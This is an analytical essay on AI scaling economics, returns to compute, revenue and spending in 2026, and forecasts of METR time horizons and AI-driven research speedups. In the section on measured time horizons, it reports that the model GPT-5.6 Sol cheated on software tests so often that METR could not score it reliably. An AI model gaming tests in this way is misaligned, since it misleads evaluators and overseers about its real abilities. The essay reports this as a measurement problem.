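OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But RL needs suitable training problems and a lot of testing, and training and testing both take longer with a larger model. Epoch AI thinks competition, especially from Anthropic in coding, left OpenAI too little time for this, so its choice of a smaller model reflected time pressure as well as the returns to compute.

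*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that trend predicts for its compute, or better, so the episode doesn't show that pre-training had stopped working. OpenAI had found another way to improve its models that took less compute.

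Epoch AI and Ord agree that further gains from RL were bound to take increasing amounts of compute, but they disagree about how much each increase in compute buys. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute is worth at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, which would justify growing RL until it used at least half of the training compute. Ord's estimate would justify growing it only to a quarter. RL compute was growing fast enough to reach either share soon. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months.

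### What is known about the models of 2026

For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't readily check the prediction, because the largest training run that Epoch AI can estimate is still Grok 4's, from 2025.

Larger runs have become possible. Two hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and comparatively little to final training runs or to serving users.

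Counts of large models are uncertain for the same reason. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and an extrapolation of earlier trends gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic has said that its frontier models had mostly stayed at or below that level, which suggests that a developer can compete at the frontier without following the trend. Muse Spark also suggests this, since Meta says that its new methods reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. According to Fortune (2026), Meta describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which the company has to show that its methods work on each generation before it trains a larger one.

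## Why companies pay for weak returns

A larger training run can be profitable even when the returns to compute are weak. The extra revenue only has to exceed the extra cost, and a model that scores a few points higher on a benchmark may be worth billions of dollars more if enough people will pay for it. The case for spending therefore depends on how much the extra compute improves the model and how much that improvement is worth.

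### Altman's argument as a formula

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop in the near future. He observes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also describes the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential in nature".

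To see what this requires, let R be the resources relative to today's, and count intelligence I in tenfold steps, so that

I = log₁₀ R.

If each step multiplies value by the same factor, 10^c, then V = V₀·10^(cI), where V₀ is today's value. Substituting for I gives

V = V₀·R^c.

The exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves a power law, in which value grows as resources raised to the power c. If c is 1/2, ten times the resources bring only 3.2 times the value. Value and cost grow at the same rate when c is 1, and value grows faster only when c is above 1, so exponential growth in value is not enough by itself to keep up with cost.

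"Super-exponential" means that c rises with intelligence. If c keeps rising, it must eventually pass 1, but perhaps too late to help. If V = V₀·10^(0.1·I²), for example, value per dollar would fall to about 1/300 of its starting level over the first five tenfold increases in cost, and would return to that level only after costs had grown ten-billion-fold. Altman gives no measurement of how fast value rises, so his third observation is a forecast.

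A company can also make money with c below 1. If it captures all the value and pays p per unit of resources, its profit is V₀·R^c − pR, which is highest where

pR = cV.

With c at 0.3, the best budget is 30% of the value the model brings in. Weak returns therefore limit how much a company should spend, but spending can still be rational. With c above 1, the company should spend as much as it can raise.

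Companies don't capture all the value, though, and the falling prices in Altman's second observation make it harder for them to do so. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, usage must grow tenfold a year to keep revenue constant. To earn more per use, the developer needs a better model.

### Ord on room to grow

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that scaling laws so impressed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because compute budgets had a lot of room to grow, even though the laws predicted weak returns. A big company could afford a model that cost thousands of times as much as the largest machine-learning experiment. The spending could also be worthwhile, since it might lead to a technology that replaces more than half of all human labour.

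Companies had room to spend much more on training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of $25,000 to $50,000 for training GPT-2, and Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, cites OpenAI's figure of $100 million for GPT-4. Costs therefore grew 2,000- to 4,000-fold in four years without exceeding what one company could afford. The same increase again would bring the cost of a single model to between $200 billion and $400 billion, so companies can't repeat such increases many more times.

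Ord adds that if financial returns grow more than proportionally with resources, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Profits from one model could pay for the next until power, chips or training text ran out. Developers may also hope to build models that can themselves improve AI methods, which would make the expensive stage of scaling temporary.

### How much a larger model helps a professional

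Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments to measure how compute affects productivity. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators to work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or with no model. Each text took about ten minutes. Three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and participants earned a bonus for each text graded six or higher.

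Access to a model cut the translators' average time from 601 seconds to 414. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. The extra compute cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half of the translators and by 4.9% for the faster half.

A gain of 16.1% for ten times the compute implies an exponent of about 0.065, which is close to Kaplan's exponent for loss and far below 1. But a developer pays for training once, and every user benefits. Suppose a model is used by a million workers who each produce $50,000 of output a year, and they gain as much as the translators did.

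| Increase in training budget | Extra cost | Extra output a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.9 billion | $8 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $90 billion | $11 billion |

The first increase pays for itself even if the developer captures only an eighth of the extra output for one year. The second pays only if the developer can capture a large share for several years, and the third makes no sense without many more users. With ten million workers, though, the third would look about as good as the second does here. A growing market can therefore justify larger budgets for a while even if the value to each user rises slowly. (The table leaves out running costs. Lohn estimates that these grow with the square root of training costs, so a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs about 10 times as much to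 run.)

Merali's second experiment, reported in a 2025 paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gives weaker evidence. It tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who again worked with one of 13 models or with none. In one task, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report using two long IMF documents. Tasks took 26 minutes on average, and participants earned $15 for each, or $30 if their work was graded at least five out of seven.

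Ten times the compute was associated with about 6% less time on tasks, but the estimate came from 316 AI users and had a p-value of 0.31. The data are roughly consistent with anything from 16% less time to 6% more, so they neither confirm nor rule out the result for translators. Merali also reports that a year of model progress cut task time by 8%, a statistically significant result. But that calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the trend is the difference between having a model and having none. Merali's split of the gains, 56% from compute and 44% from better methods, relies on both estimates.

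The reported benefit of having AI at all, an 81% rise in basic earnings per minute, also looks too high. The 81% figure divides the gain by $0.69 a minute, the regression's baseline for one particular task. The gain is between 50% and 57% when measured against the control group's average of $0.98.

The quality results matter more for the economics. When models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, ten times the compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above six. People working without AI averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, so they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. If this is typical, people will get much of the value of a better model only once they let it do whole tasks. But participants had a plain chat interface with few tools, and on tasks that required other software,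 the gains from AI were small and not statistically significant.

Merali projects a 20% rise in US productivity over a decade by multiplying the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and a 175% productivity gain on those tasks. The last number should be a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A 175% gain makes workers 2.75 times as productive, which cuts labour costs on those tasks by 64%. Using 64% in the calculation gives a rise of about 7%.

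### Revenue and spending in 2026

AI revenue has grown faster than capital spending. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. AI revenue across the industry reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. At annual rates, industry revenue rose from roughly 19% of the five companies' capital spending to about 38%.

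The ratio is only a rough guide, because chips and buildings earn money for several years and some of the spending isn't for AI. Revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and other costs. Four of the five companies now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, and some have turned to lenders and shareholders for the difference.

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.8 times as high. Revenue per dollar of that spending rose from roughly $0.70 to about $1.70. In terms of Altman's formula, revenue grew as the 1.6 power of spending on compute.

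That exponent doesn't isolate the return to a larger model, because methods and products also improved during the same year. The fitted slope for chess programs has the same flaw. Some of the revenue may also have been taken from rivals. And much of the compute went to serving customers, whose demand has consistently exceeded the available compute, according to Anthropic. Under those conditions, twice the chips can serve about twice the demand with the same model, so diminishing returns to training don't apply to that part of the spending.

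The growth is also less secure than the yearly figures suggest. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, partly because it bought expensive computing capacity on short contracts. It has committed to about $895 billion of compute and infrastructure, half of it due before December 2030. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

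OpenAI has commitments of around $750 billion, and its revenue has stalled. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts revenue at an annual rate of $50 billion in late November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below an internal forecast. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, but GPT-6.2 had a lukewarm reception. A smooth curve relating a model's ability to its value would not show this, because one release can bring in a great deal of money and the next very little.

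Much of the recent growth has come from existing customers. Understanding AI cites data from Ramp, a payments company, showing that the share of businesses paying for Anthropic's services has hardly grown since July. But businesses that were already customers in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. This fits Altman's claim that people use much more AI as it improves and gets cheaper, though spending can't keep growing at that rate for long.

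### The "meek models" prediction

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually make large budgets a poor way to stay ahead. They compare a developer whose budget grows every year with a "meek" one who always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. The difference between their losses after t years is

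gap = K·C₀^(−k)·[(g_h·g_a)^(−kt) − (g_h·g_a·g_i)^(−kt)],

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, K and k come from the Chinchilla law, and the growth factors are 1.4 a year for hardware (g_h), 2.8 for algorithms (g_a) and 3.57 for investment (g_i). The small budget's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold.

The gap grows at first because the large budget pulls away. It later shrinks because both models approach the same floor. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak,

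t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i)/ln(g_h·g_a)]/(k·ln g_i),

which is 3.3 years with these numbers. The clock starts when the fixed budget was enough for a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017. The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not the timing of its peak. The exponent matters a lot, since Kaplan's 0.057 moves the peak to about nine years (the paper rounds this to 10).

| Years | Large budget relative to small | Gap in loss (nats) | Small model's reducible loss relative to the large model's |
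|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 1.2 times |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 7 times |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 | 19 times |

The last two columns lead to opposite conclusions, because the gap in nats almost disappears while the small model's avoidable errors become an ever larger multiple of the large model's. If errors compound over long tasks, the multiple matters more, and after 15 years the large model might manage tasks 19 times as long. Gundlach and colleagues partly allow for this by modelling tasks that need several correct answers in a row, and they find that the large developer's advantage lasts longer on these tasks.

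They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and 80 after 15 years. They take the increase as a sign of convergence, but 80 tokens is only a short paragraph, so the models would still be easy to tell apart.

People who only want to use a model catch up with the frontier much faster in this analysis, which assumes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A fixed budget per token therefore pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla law, that corresponds to at least 81 times the training compute, far more than the frontier's 14-fold growth, so these users can soon afford the leading model.

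The researchers call the paper's data inconclusive. The gap on MMLU-Pro between the best models overall and the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly, but scores have to converge as they approach the test's maximum. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models stayed constant or widened.

### Where the prediction is weakest

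The formula gives both developers the full benefit of better algorithms, but scale-dependent improvements help large budgets more. If the small developer gains only 1.5-fold a year from algorithms while the large one still gains 2.8-fold, the gap between their losses peaks at 0.37 nats after 4.3 years, instead of 0.20 nats after 3.3 years. The losses still converge eventually, but after ten years the gap is almost three times as large as in the original version. Distillation narrows the gap, since it mainly helps developers who are behind.

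The formula also assumes that everyone trains models to predict the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could change this, since models may learn skills that human text doesn't teach, and they are uncertain whether their argument would still hold. This is a serious limitation in 2026, when leading developers put so much of their effort into those methods.

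Small improvements can also matter a lot in contests. A runner who is 1% faster can win nearly every race, and in computer security, a slightly better model may find the one flaw that a defender's model missed. A company or government may pay a great deal for a better model because even a shrinking difference in loss can decide who wins.

### The gap between frontier and cheaper models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months and 7 points behind the best closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By May 2026, the average lag since January had grown to four months and 8 points. The lag is short, but it shows no sign of shrinking.

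Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October. A UK AI Security Institute study, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, found four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models* found four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

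The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the best Chinese model scored 47 on one broad index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and that the lag could reach nine months. It cites tighter export controls and stronger defences against distillation as reasons. But the index had recently changed its tests, which accounts for part of the gap.

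None of this directly tests a $1,000 training budget. The leading open models are large and expensive, and some need dozens of chips to run. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article, gives a better comparison for people with little hardware, taken from a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. In September, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader on the same index, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind.

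Customers still pay much more for leading models. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* cites a test in which the same workload cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Being a few months ahead seems to be worth a lot, at least where mistakes are expensive.

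But the lead is temporary, so a developer has to keep paying for it. If an open model matches each new frontier model within four to nine months, the developer has only that long to charge a premium for ability alone. The short lead makes spending rational for each company even if the industry gets little more for it. It also makes companies vulnerable if customers decide older models are good enough. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) quotes the chief executive of the software company SAP as saying that his firm doesn't always need the best model.

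### Lohn's projections and what happened

In a December 2023 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn converted the compute in OpenAI's scaling curve for a set of programming problems into dollars. A $10 million model would solve about 64% of the problems, a $100 million model 74%, a $1 billion model about 80% and a $1 trillion model just over 91%. The curve covers only 23 problems, and the last two figures are extrapolated well beyond the data.

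Lohn himself pointed out the flaw in using such numbers to forecast progress. A system built on GPT-4 already held the record on the full set of problems, at 94.4%. On his curve, reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The projection may describe reasonably well the returns to compute when the method is fixed, but cheaper improvements had already exceeded it before he published it.

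His expectations about spending have been less accurate. He thought companies were becoming reluctant to spend more, and he found it believable that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, since the gap between GPT models had doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. GPT-5 came out about 900 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 followed roughly a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that capital spending by the big cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had $7 billion worth of hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019.

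Lohn also saw a clear slowdown in the growth of training compute. *AI and Compute*, an earlier CSET report by Lohn and Musser (2022), had put the growth between a landmark model of 2012 and one of 2020 at 600,000-fold and argued that such growth couldn't last long. That is a little over fivefold a year, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020. The report projected that costs would become unsustainable before the end of the decade even if compute per dollar doubled every two years. The decade hasn't ended, and today's budgets leave much less room for growth than those of 2022 did.

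He was partly right about smaller models. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and many businesses now send routine work to cheap models. His main evidence was downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model was downloaded 25 times as often as the largest. He warned that download counts could understate demand for the most capable models, which their developers didn't offer for download, and those developers now earn most of the money.

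## Forecasting progress when compute growth changes

Lohn's curve failed as a forecast because it assumed fixed methods while developers were improving them. Extending a trend over time avoids that mistake, since the trend already reflects improvements in methods. But training compute also grew four- or fivefold a year over the period the trend covers, and the trend should continue only if that growth does.

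With logarithmic returns, the yearly gain from compute is proportional to the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, which is 0.60 when compute grows fourfold a year. If budgets stopped rising and compute grew only through better hardware, it would grow about 1.4-fold a year, or 0.15 tenfold increases. Progress from compute would slow to about a quarter of its former pace, even though the returns to compute hadn't changed.

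Sutton's claim is less useful for forecasting, because it predicts which kind of method will win but not when. In the earlier example, the general method needed six years to overtake the specialised one when compute grew fourfold a year. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, it would need 24 years, and Sutton's claim would be correct in both cases.

How much total progress would slow depends on how fast methods keep improving. On Ord's figures, effective compute has been growing twelvefold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold and methods kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, and progress would continue at 58% of its previous pace. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also take compute. If improvement in methods slowed in step with compute growth, total progress would fall to a quarter of its previous pace too.

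### Time horizons as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their first equation is

Y = F(A·C),

where Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the multiplier that turns it into effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas,

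dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ,

where E is the compute used for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly as methods improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. If A grew faster, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas would outweigh the extra experiments, and A's growth would slow. At the recent rate of compute growth, this adjustment takes only months.

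If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so growing fourfold a year is twice as fast as growing twofold. Because the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, γ must have been steady too, which makes F a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

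This result depends heavily on the assumed equations. Two quantities that both grew exponentially over the same years will look proportional however they are related, and the historical data include no slowdown that could help show the relationship. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one prediction separately. Within a family of models that share a method, the time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line, with the same slope in every family.

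The team used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The Llama models attempted METR's tasks directly, though under less careful conditions than usual, and the team estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation across 30 data points.

The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little text for its size. The team used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, and substituted that for the actual compute. The single slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

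The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so models trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. That gain lies between the 1.4-fold gain implied by the Chinchilla exponent and the fourfold gain implied by Ho's fits for the capabilities index. The slope also implies that methods have improved about 3.5-fold a year, though the confidence interval is about 2-fold to 37-fold. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and any other theory with a constant γ would pass it.

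### How long a slowdown would delay milestones

The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, reported in the press in September 2025, and assumes that chips keep improving at the past rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% success on these tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

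A slowdown delays harder milestones more because they require more doublings of the time horizon after it begins. If the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling would take 7 months longer, so a goal three doublings away would be delayed by 21 months and one eight doublings away by 56 months. A model's time horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so reaching a given task length at 80% takes more doublings and would be delayed longer.

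The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could also mean that returns weaken as compute grows. When the team allowed for this, the fit improved slightly, to 97.2%, and the delays grew. For one-week tasks at 50% success, the delay was seven years instead of two. If returns do weaken, the main forecast understates how much a slowdown would delay progress.

### When compute growth might slow

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to end, since Epoch AI expects them to reach their practical limit around 2027. If nothing replaced them, training compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold.

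Chip supply would take longer to limit the growth of training runs. The leading runs have been growing twice as fast as chip sales, so if that continued, a run's share of the year's new chips would double annually. Starting from 2%, it would reach 100% in less than six years. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the limit would come sooner than that.

If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $100 million, a single model would cost $1 trillion around 2030, roughly what the world invests in AI chips and data centres in a year. Growing revenue could support larger budgets for a while. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's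 revenue has since stalled, and even if revenue kept growing at Anthropic's recent pace, the size of the economy would limit spending within several years.

Text could become scarce sooner. We can extend Hoffmann's projections to estimate that a compute-optimal run of about 10²⁸ FLOP would need 240 trillion tokens, the size of the unfiltered web collection that Mohri's team considered. Such a run would use roughly 20 to 25 times the compute of Grok 4, or about two years of growth at the recent rate. Repeating text, generating new text and moving compute into reinforcement learning would all postpone the limit.

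Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electric power as the tightest constraint and chip manufacturing next. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute, a level that would be reached in 2029 if compute grew fivefold a year from 2025. Whitfill and colleagues also cite a later Epoch AI argument that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute. Together, the estimate and the argument make a slowdown before 2030 fairly likely, but we can't tell from them whether growth will fall to threefold a year or to 1.4-fold, a difference that shifts the forecast by years.

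### Measured time horizons

METR's measurements are already ahead of the old trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures up to Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives the later ones.

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
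| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First half of 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours |

A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5's three hours, would give about 5.4 hours in February 2026 and 8 hours in June. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate is well above the February figure, but its confidence interval includes 5.4 hours, so that result alone can't establish that progress has sped up. The result for Claude Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because even the lower bound of its confidence interval is twice the trend value.

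The test is running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its updated set. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested, which made its results hard to score. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update on public models, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

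### Why progress sped up after 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives clearer evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI found in 2025 that growth in the best score had sped up in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. In November 2026 Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the earlier trend. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or about 19 points a year, though comparing two record-setting models is sensitive to noise.

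Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. On three of four measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a mathematics index), two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, and they lead to very different forecasts.

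The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML machine-learning tests, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If reinforcement learning explains the faster pace, progress should stay uneven across subjects, and it should slow once developers can no longer multiply reinforcement learning compute cheaply. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but outsiders don't know how much further that compute can grow.

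An unusually large training run could explain a short burst of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation for Claude Mythos Preview. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If it used more compute than the trend implied, progress in later models should slow towards the earlier pace as compute returns to trend. The author couldn't find reliable compute figures, and Anthropic's later progress makes the explanation less convincing.

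Better data could keep progress fast even if compute grew slowly, as long as developers could keep buying or generating good examples. If AI systems are speeding up AI research, progress should accelerate further as those systems improve.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that results from real work lag far behind. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's data predict.

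OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. It estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through these four numbers puts the time horizon at 50% success at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These horizons are far below METR's figures for public models, but they double about every five months, faster than the old trend. At 80% success, the same curve gives only 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, though these two figures lie far outside the data. iXBT also notes that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Still, forecasters may have to expect much slower progress in reliable AI than in AI that succeeds half the time.

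### Whether AI researchers would need more compute

Whitfill's forecast assumes that compute for experiments is the only input that limits research on methods. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without any additional hardware. The alternative is to treat research labour as a second input that can partly replace compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E^λ with

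(E^(1−α)·L^α)^λ,

where L is labour and α is its weight. Using estimates for OpenAI of α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95, and a staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

That small correction applies to human staff. AI labour could grow much faster. On the same estimates, research labour growing about 6.7-fold a year would offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. According to iXBT, the total working time of agents at OpenAI has already risen elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher's day, though an hour of an agent's work is usually worth less than an hour of a researcher's.

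We can also use the formula to ask whether the process would sustain itself. Suppose a company's chips stay the same, and the number of AI researchers it can run on them grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of methods is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), so research keeps accelerating only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. With the OpenAI estimates it is 0.64, so the growth rate falls as methods improve. If experiments needed no compute, α would be 1 and the result would be 0.95, close enough to 1 that a modest error in the estimate would reverse the answer. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI researchers become better as well as more numerous.

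There is little evidence on how heavily to weight compute. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If either loss would slow research equally, α is about 0.41, so compute matters more than the other estimate implies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute may become a tighter constraint as other obstacles ease. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but agent use and available compute had both increased, so the record doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

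### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from an 11-week investigation by METR, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

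Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it estimated AI's share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. AI helped mainly by assisting human researchers, and few of its contributions were fully autonomous.

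If training compute kept growing at the same rate while the pace of progress doubled, a forecast that ties progress to compute, such as Whitfill's formula, would have missed the speedup. The formula could still be right, because it uses total research compute, including experiments, which may have grown faster than training compute. But if γ is 0.45 and compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the old pace would require methods to improve about 49-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. That is near the top of Ho's range of 2 to 50 for all stages of training.

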